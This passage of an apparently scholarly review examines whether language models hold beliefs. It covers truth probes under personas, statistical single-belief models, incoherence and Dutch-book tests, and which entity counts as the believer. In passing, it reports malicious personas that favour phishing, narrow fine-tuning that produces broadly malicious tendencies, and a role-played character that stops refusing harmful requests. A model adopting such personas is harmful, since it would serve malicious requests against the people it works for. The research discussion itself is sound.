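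Three further tests examined what the probes had been tracking. In the first, examples in the context window made the false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the prompt described a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and left the model free to agree with her or not. In the third, only the wrong answer obeyed an instruction about brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and all but one scored the wrong answer above the right one in the bracket test. The exception scored false answers above true ones in other tests.

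The researchers then trained a simple probe on plain facts, their negations, and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. The probe scored 0.976 when both answers were given under the same persona prompt, passed all three further tests perfectly, and stayed at 0.90 or above on every model. The persona score is better evidence than the three perfect scores, because the training material was designed to remove the confusions those tests check for. A model's default belief was evidently still readable while it spoke as someone who denied that belief, although the signal was weakest for fictional characters such as the wizard.

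This agrees with Sturgeon and colleagues. A difference between models is unlikely to explain the conflict, since Gemma 3 27B is also the model whose signals inverted in the conversation about chakras. Unusual beliefs can't be the whole cause either, because the personas included an astrologer and a life coach who thinks that intentions control coin tosses. The main remaining difference is the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line prompt and a single question, and they say they have yet to test longer conversations. In the replayed conversations, the model had already seemed to assert, over many turns, the claims it was then asked about. The probes also differ in their details. Running the new probe on the chakra conversation would show which of these differences matters.

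### What a probe can settle

A probe is most informative when the signal it measures differs from the model's answer. If a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat while the signal for a round Earth stays high, the model still has the information and probably hasn't changed its belief. More likely, it is pretending or the role affects only how it speaks. This inference is safer for facts learned in training than for Jayabahu's secret number, because the number appears in the prompt.

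A model's truth signal could invert because the cue engages a different subset of its beliefs and temporarily changes what it treats as true, as the activation account predicts. But the signal would also invert if the probe had learned to track the speaker's opinion, even if what the model treats as true hadn't changed. The Nora test helps to rule out such a probe, and any study that offers an inverted signal as evidence of activation should include a similar test.

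Retraining a probe can also make a model's truth signal appear to flip. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B the secret-number game under 14 different system prompts. Probes fitted separately to each prompt's conversations with allies scored from 0.08 to 1.00 on conversations with rivals, as though some prompts had reversed the signal. A single probe, fitted to one reference prompt and reused unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one prompt, the newly fitted probe scored 0.080 and the reused probe 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfect with allies.

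None of these experiments shows that a model uses its truth signal in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. The best hint is a modest correlation from Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned characters defended about 7 percent of the claims with fairly low probe scores and 27 percent of those with fairly high ones. Lampinen and colleagues intervened on the activity just before Gemma answered, not on the signal that their main results describe. A push that made Gemma say "yes" more often in an empty conversation made it say "yes" less often after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the push had much the same effect before and after the conversation. A test of use therefore has to take place in the conversation where the belief is in question, because an intervention that works in an empty conversation may have the opposite effect there.

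## Whether one underlying belief can explain the varying answers

A doctor who thinks a patient has about a 30 percent chance of kidney disease may write "25%" on one form, tick "somewhat unlikely" on another, and still order a test because missing the disease would be harmful. One belief is enough to produce all three responses. A language model's varying answers could have the same explanation. The model would have one degree of belief about each question, each way of asking would measure it with some error, and belief subsets would not be needed to explain the variation.

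The strongest alternative to activation is that one underlying belief produces the varying answers. This resembles the idea that one vague belief lies behind a person's two guesses about airports. Smolin and Wilder turned the single-belief explanation into a statistical model that can be tested against other answers.

### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder assume that a language model that has read a patient's profile has a degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, that the patient has kidney disease. Nobody can observe z directly, but it can be inferred from the model's answers, which depend on it in two ways.

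When the researchers ask for a probability, the answers scatter around z. If z is 0.30, the language model might answer 0.25 once and 0.35 the next time, but the average would be 0.30. When they ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, the chance of a yes depends on z as follows:

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

The odds of something with a 20 percent probability are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. β, which is always positive, determines how sharply the decision depends on the belief. α and β together determine the threshold, the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely. Each prompt has one α and one β for all patients, and each patient has one z for all prompts.

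If the threshold is 20 percent and β is 2, the language model will test a patient with a z of 0.20 half the time, one with a z of 0.40 about 88 percent of the time, and one with a z of 0.10 about 16 percent of the time. If β is 10, it will almost always test the patient with a z of 0.40 and almost never the one with a z of 0.10, which is close to following a fixed rule.

The statistical model treats the answers as independent once z is fixed. If a language model's percentages and decisions rise and fall together from patient to patient, z must therefore account for all of that shared variation. If the language model used one belief for percentages and an unrelated one for decisions, its percentages would not help predict its decisions.

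### Sixteen ways of asking

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the models judged whether patients in a US health survey had kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two versions of a social science survey would produce the higher average response.

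Every model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts called for a probability, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 called for a decision. One simply asked whether to test the patient, and the other twelve supplied a rule in one of three forms:

- test the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent;
- accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
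- treat a missed case as four times as costly as an unnecessary test.

These rules are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result, because a bet at 4 to 1 breaks even at 20 percent (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Smolin and Wilder also wrote versions for thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent.

They estimated α, β and the other parameters from most of the cases. For the rest, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases that the language model had answered differently and checking whether the prediction put them in the right order. Guessing would score 50 percent. The predictions were right in about 80 to 95 percent of comparisons for the most capable models and were much less accurate for weaker ones.

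For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate when the researchers estimated the parameters from two of the three forms of rule and predicted the third, and when they did the same with the three domains. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Smolin and Wilder also calculated the degree of belief at which each model switched from no to yes. For the strongest model they examined closely, this was near the instructed threshold in all three forms, so framing made little difference. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the form. For example, they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, which Smolin and Wilder note could be due to risk aversion. They suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but don't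 hold them as exact probabilities.

Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not improve the predictions. This is evidence that the language models did not use separate beliefs for percentages, bets and costs. But the statistical model can accommodate some differences between prompts, because each prompt has its own α. If one prompt made a language model readier to say yes about every patient, the statistical model would fit a lower threshold for that prompt and still predict well.

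A single hidden number for each claim can't explain a reliable change in which of two claims a model rates as more likely. Suppose that, in the conversation about a first-aid course, a model gives a 90 percent chance that being overweight raises the risk of arthritis and a 10 percent chance that cracking your knuckles does. In the conversation about household remedies, it gives 60 and 70 percent. Because every β is positive, no choice of thresholds could produce both orders from one fixed pair of beliefs. If the reversal recurred over many repetitions, each conversation would need its own degrees of belief.

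### How reasoning shapes the belief

All 16 prompts told the model to reason in writing before it answered, and that reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. To find out how much this variation matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, without giving a number, for each of 30 cases per domain. The model then stated a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

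About half the variance in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. If the answers to one case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, answers that follow the same reasoning will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. Part of the belief therefore takes shape as the model reasons, so much of the scatter is not error in measuring a belief that was fixed beforehand.

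The researchers then gave the models all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still predicted each other fairly well, presumably because they came from the same weights.

Zaller and Feldman's account of surveys fits these results. The weights contain many considerations about a patient, each attempt at reasoning brings up some of them, and the stated probability follows from those. No cue selects the considerations, so the variation does not come from the setting activating different beliefs. But once the reasoning is in the context window, it affects every later answer. *From Drift to Coherence* describes a related effect in which a model's probabilities drift early in a sequence of repeated answers to the same question.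 A coherent forecaster's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow has reason to be more confident today.

The single-belief account therefore works best for one instance that has already done its reasoning. Different instances can hold different beliefs about the same case.

### Evidence of incoherence

Other studies have found that models' probabilities conflict with their actions or with each other. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven models for their beliefs about open questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, then had them bet on the answers. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79 percent of the time, and several models' bets matched less than half the time. Yet each model chose sides fairly consistently under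 two different betting goals, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9.

This could mean that one belief guided the bets and another the stated probabilities. But the betting prompt included the market's probability and described the market as fair, while the first prompt did neither. A model that accepted the market's figure would expect no gain from betting on either side, so its choice would reveal little about its beliefs. The researchers also measured some beliefs by forcing a one-letter answer without any reasoning. The choice of measure can greatly affect the result. When Pal and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B defended its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones, it scored 0.59 with one measure of confidence and 0.04 with another, on a scale from −1 to 1.

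In a second experiment, the researchers gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the one Bayes' rule implied, given the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. The root-mean-square gap ranged from about 24 to 50 percentage points across models. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the real diagnosis less well than the first. These were older models that answered with a single character, and it is hard to estimate the probability of a whole set of measurements. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which models that used more reasoning tokens broke fewer axioms of rational choice, so more reasoning may help.

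A stated probability may also leave out information the model has. Suppose a model gives 300 patients the same 30 percent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 100 of them. If 50 percent of those 100 have the disease but only 20 percent of the other 200 do, the model's decisions contained information that its percentages did not. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this in four medical tasks, with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

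In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. For most models the amount was small. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and by 15 percent for Llama. Telling the models that their answers would be scored by squared error changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's stated probabilities about as much as repeating the question in the same words did, but changed Llama's far more. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on their inferred z and found that, for highly capable models, the decisions contained very little information that z did not.

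Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a patient is equally likely to smoke or not, and the chance of disease is 40 percent for a smoker and 20 percent for a non-smoker, the overall chance has to be 30 percent. The models generally broke this rule by a wide margin, and those whose decisions matched their stated beliefs were not necessarily better at following it. The two kinds of consistency are separate. Someone who always gives rain a 60 percent chance and no rain a 50 percent chance is incoherent, but an observer could still predict their bets.

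Models can do better by being incoherent. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some came close to Bayes' rule and others followed a learned shortcut, and the shortcuts often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places, so calculating exactly from it gives worse answers. A shortcut can evidently draw on something this picture leaves out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, beliefs measured inside the model followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs it stated. This suggests that some of the error arises when the model puts a belief into words. The difference shrank as the games went on.

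These results are compatible with a single degree of belief that models report and revise imperfectly. The firmness of a belief is harder to explain this way, because z describes only what a model believes at one moment. Li and colleagues brought models to the same estimate of a coin's bias using either a list of tosses or a summary of the counts, then gave them the same 16 additional tosses. In five of the six models they could examine most closely, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. An observer who had inferred the same z in both cases could not have predicted this difference.

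### Whether models ought to be coherent

Incoherence counts against a model only if the model ought to be coherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational things from arational ones. Irrational things, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, break rules that apply to them, while the rules don't apply to arational things, such as a toaster.

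They argue that a model with only pre-training is arational. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are a chef. The internal states of a pre-trained model serve their purpose if they help predict text, whether or not they are true. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that made everything consistent would predict it less well, much as in Andreas's encyclopedia. If developers reward truthful answers in post-training, truth becomes part of the internal states' purpose. The states can then count as beliefs, and they need to be coherent because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

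For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.6. Its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances from the truth, which is 0.45 if it rains (0.3² + 0.6²) and 0.65 if it doesn't (0.7² + 0.4²). A model that gave 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, so it would be more accurate whether or not it rains. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible case, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

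Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a language model's degree of belief in a claim p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of a yes by the combined probability of a yes or a no. If the model would say yes with probability 0.6, no with 0.2 and something else with 0.2, its degree of belief is 0.75. Smolin and Wilder treat an answer like this as one imperfect measurement among many. Hofweber and colleagues define the degree of belief by this ratio, so if an irrelevant sentence before the question changes the ratio, the belief itself has changed. That makes it hard to distinguish a change in the belief from an error in measuring it.

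Hofweber and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet judge how well models meet the requirement, since a contradiction may be a failure of reasoning or a faithful record of contradictory training text. In a companion study, they trained a model on partly synthetic text with a controlled amount of contradiction, and its probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They also argue that rules for revising beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, don't yet apply to language models, because models don't perceive the world and so have no clear equivalent of evidence. This seems too strict, because a model that reads a patient's test results has evidence in the ordinary sense, and we can fairly ask whether it uses that evidence well.

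### Irrelevant remarks

The three forms of rule in Smolin and Wilder's experiment test framing, but the bets and thresholds don't test incidental cues. The 16 prompts about each patient contained the same profile and differed openly in the task, and none mentioned a different setting or included an irrelevant remark. A model could therefore have one degree of belief across all 16 prompts and a different one if the same prompts came up in another kind of conversation. The large effects of setting on models' preferences between countries might lead us to expect this.

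The closest test of irrelevant remarks is *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026). Andrews and Sarkar showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, using a separate conversation for each range. If the answers conflict, someone can place a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that guarantees a profit, as the trader did with the ticket buyer. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. Buying bets on the separate ranges for 0.7833 and selling one on the combined range for 0.8167 guarantees a profit of 0.0334. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

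Most of Andrews and Sarkar's experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the most coherent of the 15 they tested. The guaranteed profit from betting against it averaged 0.002, compared with 0.2 for the least coherent model. They then added a short note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest effects, about tenfold, came from notes saying that the user felt optimistic or that the user's "gut" put the probability at 70 percent, which could count as weak evidence, unlike the coffee or the battery. Noise is unlikely to explain this model's incoherence, since 95 percent of its answers without a note were identical across five attempts.

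These notes are clearly incidental cues, and they affected the answers, but they don't seem to have engaged a different set of beliefs. If a mention of coffee had switched the model to another coherent view of the stock, as Lewis switched between pictures of Princeton, the 14 answers would have changed together and still fitted one another, but they fitted less well. The number 70 in the battery note plausibly pulled many of the answers towards itself, including those for a range and its complement, which can't both become more likely. That would be an error in reporting a belief, which favours the single-belief account. The same note may also have engaged different beliefs for different ranges. Andrews and Sarkar measured how well the answers fitted together, not how each one moved, so their results don't settle this.

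When they asked about all 14 ranges in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that probabilities from separate conversations often broke the rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation. Seeing the questions together may expose a clash, as it did for Lewis. But a model that can see all its answers may adjust the numbers until they add up, even if it had no coherent view of the stock beforehand.

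## Whose beliefs they are when the persona changes

Suppose a user is planning a school lesson on planets with a language model and asks whether there is life elsewhere in the galaxy. The model, in its usual assistant persona, says yes and builds the lesson around that. Another user has spent an hour with the same model picking apart ghost stories and miracle cures, and the model now writes as a sceptic. When this user asks the same question, the model says no and plans a different lesson. Neither user has mentioned any evidence about other planets, and the model keeps its answer in both conversations when the user repeats the question or argues back.

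This looks like activation, but activation requires the same believer to give both answers. If the assistant and the sceptic are separate believers, the hour of debunking changed who was answering rather than engaging a different part of one believer's beliefs.

The individuation problem, as philosophers call it, is the problem of deciding which of a model's outputs belong to the same mind. Beckmann and Butlin point out that it arises even for people who attribute mental states to models only as a useful fiction, since they still have to decide who the fiction is about.

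### The model, the instance and the thread

The model itself is the obvious candidate for the holder of these beliefs. Both answers came from the same weights. If a belief is a lasting disposition, it most plausibly belongs to the model, because the weights last longer than anything else in the system.

David Chalmers rejects the model as the believer for three reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise. A model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. Unlike an instance, it doesn't change when a user tells it something. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent character fits all of its behaviour. The last reason shouldn't worry a defender of fragmentation, who expects one believer to hold conflicting beliefs, as Lewis did with his two pictures of Princeton. But a model can write as almost anyone, and knowing that a believer holds nearly every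 view doesn't help predict its next answer.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are interpretationists, with a view of belief close to Dennett's. They hold that the right believer is whichever entity's behavior we can predict well by attributing to it a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, provided we don't divide the system too finely. A theorist who assigned a separate believer to every answer would predict nothing, just like an access table with a separate row for every answer.

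Goldstein and Lederman agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole fails as the holder of the beliefs. An instance is a better candidate, because someone who has read the conversation about ghosts can predict the sceptical lesson. They describe an instance as wanting to be helpful, honest and harmless while also pursuing whatever goals the prompt sets.

An instance in this sense is separate from the machine that runs it. A company may process one reply in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor can handle many conversations at once. The same hardware could be producing both the assistant's lesson plan and the sceptic's.

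A company can also switch models during a conversation, for example by sending hard questions to a slower model that reasons longer. If each instance is a believer, the user has talked to two believers without noticing. Chalmers avoids this result by identifying the believer with the thread, a chain of instances that each continue the conversation from the one before. In his Simons Foundation talk, he describes the things we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

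The main argument for attributing the beliefs to the thread is that it lasts as long as the user's conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes Chalmers's comparison of the thread to an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart between them, but it is still real, and a shopper can put things in it and find them there later. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that he concentrates on mechanics and leaves out subjective experience. That omission is a gap in an account of minds, but a dispositional account of belief doesn't need to include subjective experience.

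Beckmann and Butlin raise a more damaging objection, that switching models partway through a conversation brings in a new mind. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the line, which ended "like a starving rabbit". Suppose the company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model can't use the old one's internal states, so it rereads the conversation and builds its own, and it may end the line with "habit" instead. When the same model moves to another server, it usually rereads the text too, but it arrives at almost exactly the same states.

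They seem right about this, at least for beliefs. If the model changed between two answers in a thread, the difference could come from the new weights rather than from any cue.

### Birch's doubt about persistence

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks users are mistaken when they feel that one friend or assistant is there throughout a conversation, and he calls this the "persisting interlocutor illusion". In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. He compares this to a patient seeing a different doctor at each appointment, where even detailed notes don't make the doctors one person. He grants that each step might reconstruct beliefs and desires that suit the conversation so far, but he expects them to differ a good deal from the previous step's.

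*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* challenges the comparison with a doctor reading notes. A doctor brings a different brain and different recent experiences to the notes, whereas a language model has only the text to go on. A closer parallel would be a doctor whose brain had been reset to the same state and who had lived through exactly the same experiences. The post draws on Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions, whatever causes it. Random sampling needn't break that continuity. If someone lists five things they might do this afternoon, lets a random device choose, and goes for the walk it picks, the walk still came from their intentions.

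Beckmann and Butlin add that far more than the transcript connects one step to the next. As a model produces each token, it draws on internal states from all the earlier ones. They count 64,000 channels carrying these states by the 101st token in Llama 3 70B. Some of the states resemble beliefs and intentions, like the plan to end on "rabbit". Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also oppose Birch, whose position they call illusionism about characters. They argue it is plausible that the characters in these conversations are real and have minds.

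Birch's main concern is consciousness, and his doubt is weaker when applied to belief. If the same weights and the same text reliably restore a disposition, then the disposition has lasted in the sense that matters for predicting answers. But neither reply connects the assistant's conversation to the sceptic's, because the two conversations share no text.

### Personas as believers

Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates for what a mind is. On what they call the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona's behaviour in every conversation where that persona appears.

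Both views are attractive because personas are coherent. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who have talked to a language model at length, and the writers repeatedly report their belief that a conscious being, which Chalmers calls Aura, has emerged. Users can reach Aura without instructing the model to produce it, so a theory that included Aura as a separate character would predict what it says better than Goldstein and Lederman's formula of helpfulness plus the prompt's goals, which would not predict it.

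Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much it likes a task. The signal follows the preferences of whichever persona is active. When the model acts as the assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in a malicious persona it is strong for phishing. The evidence is more mixed for signals that track truth, because researchers could often still read the ordinary assistant's beliefs from a model's activity while it spoke as someone who denied them.

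For Beckmann and Butlin, a persona must be a stable profile that recurs and shapes answers on many subjects. They find partial evidence for three: the Assistant, a malicious persona and Aura. Darwin is a role, which changes the model's surface behavior while the underlying persona stays the same. An assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, although a model pushed deeply enough into the character does not.

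The sceptic in the example may therefore just be the Assistant being more doubtful than usual. If it differs from the Assistant only about ghosts, cures and aliens, treating it as a separate believer explains little. The case for a second believer is much stronger if the sceptic also has its own values and keeps them when the conversation turns to money or friendship.

Memory is the main difficulty for the instance-persona view. Phineas Gage was a responsible, well-liked railway worker until an iron rod passed through his frontal lobe and left him impulsive and difficult. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", yet the usual view is that he was the same man with a changed character. A defender of the instance-persona view can reply that Gage was the same man because he had the same body, and that a language model has no such body. But Gage also kept his memories, and a persona that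 arises halfway through a conversation keeps its predecessor's, because it can draw on everything the predecessor wrote and on the internal traces of how it came to write it. The instance-persona view would have to count this persona as a new mind with another mind's memories.

Beckmann and Butlin found a second oddity in a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B. They kept the model near the Assistant while it wrote its replies in a conversation that otherwise led to Aura. During the user's messages, its position on the Assistant Axis was nearly the same as in the unaltered conversation, which suggests that the model may have been using the axis to represent the user. If so, either the persona stops existing whenever the user speaks, or being ready to return is enough for it to continue. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the second view.

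The model-persona view has the opposite strengths. Someone whose account has been deleted might coax Aura out of the same model in a new conversation and feel that they had got back the Aura they knew. On this view, they would be right, even though the new conversation carries over no memory of the old one. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer's captors run many copies of his uploaded mind at once and wipe the copies' memories every day. Viewers have little trouble thinking of all the copies as him.

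A persona spread over many conversations can also believe p in one and not-p in another. If one user tells Aura about a recent event and a second user tells it something incompatible, each instance has good reason to believe what it was told. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind branches, and that conflicting branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the difference in both cases. Smolin and Wilder found that chance can also lead two instances to different beliefs, which this answer doesn't cover. The view also requires real boundaries between personas, and the evidence for those is still partial. If post-training ever removed every persona except the Assistant, each model would contain one mind, and the view would amount to saying that the model is the believer.

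### Role-play and a book that disagrees with itself

Murray Shanahan's account of role-play could be taken to mean that there is no believer at all, because the model is very unlike a person and the characters it plays are too fleeting to have beliefs of their own. Shanahan thinks the issue is especially delicate when a system plays a distribution of characters at once instead of a single fixed one. Before the model answers the question about alien life, it may be partway between the assistant and the sceptic. If so, there is no fact yet about whose answer it will be.

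Some characters, however, are less fleeting. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports developed very similar malicious tendencies, which suggests that both kinds of training brought out something already in the models.

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, made a related point to *MIT Technology Review*, quoted in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*. If page five of a book says the best food is pizza and page 17 says it is pasta, he sees no sense in asking what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!"

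The comparison suits the weights better than it suits an instance, because an instance that prefers pizza can plan a dinner and order accordingly, which a page can't do. Still, the comparison fits Andreas's view that only the authors a model imitates have beliefs.

Batson's comparison grew out of the experiment on bananas. Jeffrey writes in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that Claude's separate mechanisms help explain why models contradict themselves without any sign of noticing. Claude was answering as the Assistant throughout, so dividing the model by persona would not remove such contradictions. On the persona views, each believer is more coherent than the model as a whole, but its beliefs could still be fragmented.

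### What depends on the choice

The table applies each candidate to the assistant and the sceptic, assuming the sceptic is a separate persona. In the last column, the assistant answers yes early in a conversation and has become the sceptic by the end.

| Candidate | Two conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One believer with conflicting beliefs | One believer with conflicting beliefs |
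| Instance | Two believers who disagree | One believer whose answer changes |
| Thread | Two believers who disagree | One believer whose answer changes, even if the company switches models |
| Persona within an instance | Two believers who disagree | Two believers, one after the other |
| Persona across instances | Two believers, both also active in other conversations | The same two believers |
| None | Two texts that differ | One text that changes |

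If the sceptic is only a role, attributing beliefs to the persona within an instance gives the same results as attributing them to the instance, and attributing them to the persona across instances means that a single believer gives both answers.

Contradictory beliefs are inconsistent only if the same believer holds both. Two people who disagree about whether alien life exists may both be reasonable. Likewise, if each instance of a model is a separate believer, an instance that says yes doesn't need to change its answer just because another says no. If the model itself is the believer, one of its beliefs is false and it has a reason to revise something, even though the conflict never comes up in either conversation.

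Whether we treat the instance, the persona or the model as the believer also determines what an answer is evidence about. If each instance is a believer, an answer is evidence about the beliefs in that conversation, and finding out what "the model" thinks is like polling a town. If the believer is a persona that spans conversations, the Assistant's answer is evidence about what the Assistant believes in every conversation, but not about what the sceptic believes. If the model is the believer, the Assistant's and the sceptic's answers each reflect only part of its beliefs.

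An access table can have one row for the ordinary setting and another for the hour of debunking without settling most of this question, because the candidate answers differ only over which rows describe the same believer. Goldstein and Lederman's test is a sensible way to decide this for prediction, but the answer can differ for other purposes. Jones and colleagues (2026), whom Beckmann and Butlin cite, argue that language models can be counted at different levels in different contexts. We can treat the instance as the believer to predict how a conversation will continue, but we need both rows to know what the weights make possible.

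With people, we seldom have to ask whose beliefs they are. Lewis's two pictures of Princeton were both his, because the same man walked down Nassau Street and rode the train, and because he could remember both pictures, notice the conflict and fix it. A friend can challenge Egan's billiard-playing philosopher about causes in the middle of a game, and the philosopher has to answer for both views. Body and memory usually go together, so it rarely matters which of them makes someone the same believer. To separate them, philosophers have to imagine a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a replica on Mars. In language models, the nearest equivalents are separated all the time. Two conversations with the same model share weights but no memory, and a conversation that passes to a different model keeps its transcript but not its weights.

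## What a stated view shows, and how to test it

Most people who want to know what a language model thinks ask it once, in whatever words come to mind. The reply comes from one instance with one text in its context window, so it helps fill in one row of the model's access table and leaves the others blank. It shows that the model gives this answer at least some of the time in this condition, but a second try may produce the opposite answer.

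For some purposes one answer is enough. If someone claims that a model would never attack a stranger's computer, a single attack refutes that claim. Claims about what a model generally thinks need more evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes says that p | One answer |
| The model usually says that p when asked in these words | Many answers to the same prompt, each from a fresh instance |
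| The model believes that p | Steady answers across the conditions that matter, and choices that fit them |
| The model is neutral about p | Balanced answers in each condition, not only on average |
| The model never acts as if p were false | No number of runs, though many runs can show that it is rare |

A model that answers yes 86 percent of the time will still give twenty yeses in a row about one time in 20, so twenty out of twenty does not rule out exceptions. Neutrality is the easiest claim to get wrong, because a model that sets out both sides of a political question for everyone can have the same average score as one that agrees with whichever side the user seems to favour.

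Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait as a score that a model gets on a specified distribution of inputs, such as its percentage of truthful answers. The model has the trait consistently if the score varies little when they sample again. In one experiment they asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings, and counted how often a model that accepted the first two claims also accepted the third. They conclude that models can show consistent beliefs on the inputs tested, but warn that answers to questions give only limited evidence of belief. On this approach, "the model believes p" always means "the model believes p on these inputs", so a reader needs to know which inputs were used.

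### Setting up the test

Suppose a health charity is considering using a language model on its helpline and wants to know whether the model believes p, the claim that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis.

The tester starts by listing the conditions in which the model will need the belief. Records of real calls are probably the best source for this list. Some callers will ask about the habit directly. Others will mention it while asking for hand exercises, or bring it up after half an hour on a different subject. The charity's system prompt will always be in the context window. A bare question in an empty context window matches none of these conditions, although it is the easiest to test.

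Next, the tester separates cues that should change the answer, such as a report of a new medical trial, from cues that should not, such as the wording of the question or a remark about coffee. The tester could write ten wordings and put each to the model twenty times with a note describing a large trial that found a link with arthritis and twenty times without it, for 400 answers in total. A good reasoner would answer much the same under all ten wordings, and would be less sure of p under each one when the note is included. If the tester changed the wording and added the note at the same time, nobody could tell which had changed the answer.

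Testing only one kind of cue favors the wrong models. A model that ignored every cue would score perfectly on a test of incidental cues. The model that Ma and colleagues trained to resist pressure also corrected fewer of its errors.

Each try needs a fresh instance. The tester should also ask in half the tries whether the habit is harmless and in the other half whether it causes arthritis. Otherwise a model that tends to say yes will seem to believe whatever the tester suggested.

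The tester then looks at what the model does when nobody asks about p. For example, the tester could request a daily routine for a pianist who cracks her knuckles before playing and whose mother has arthritis. If the routine tells her to stop, the model may be treating the habit as a cause of arthritis. It may just be cautious, so the tester makes the same request for a pianist who drums her fingers on the table, a habit nobody links to arthritis. A consistent difference between the routines is evidence about the belief.

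This stage will often confirm the answers for ordinary factual judgements, since Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models' decisions well from a single stated probability. It is still worth doing because the exceptions can be serious.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose the charity tests two models without the note, trying each of the ten wordings twenty times per model. Model A agrees with p in 95 percent of tries under the five wordings that use clinical terms, and in 15 percent under the five that use everyday terms. Model B agrees in 55 percent of tries under every wording. Both models agree 110 times out of 200 overall.

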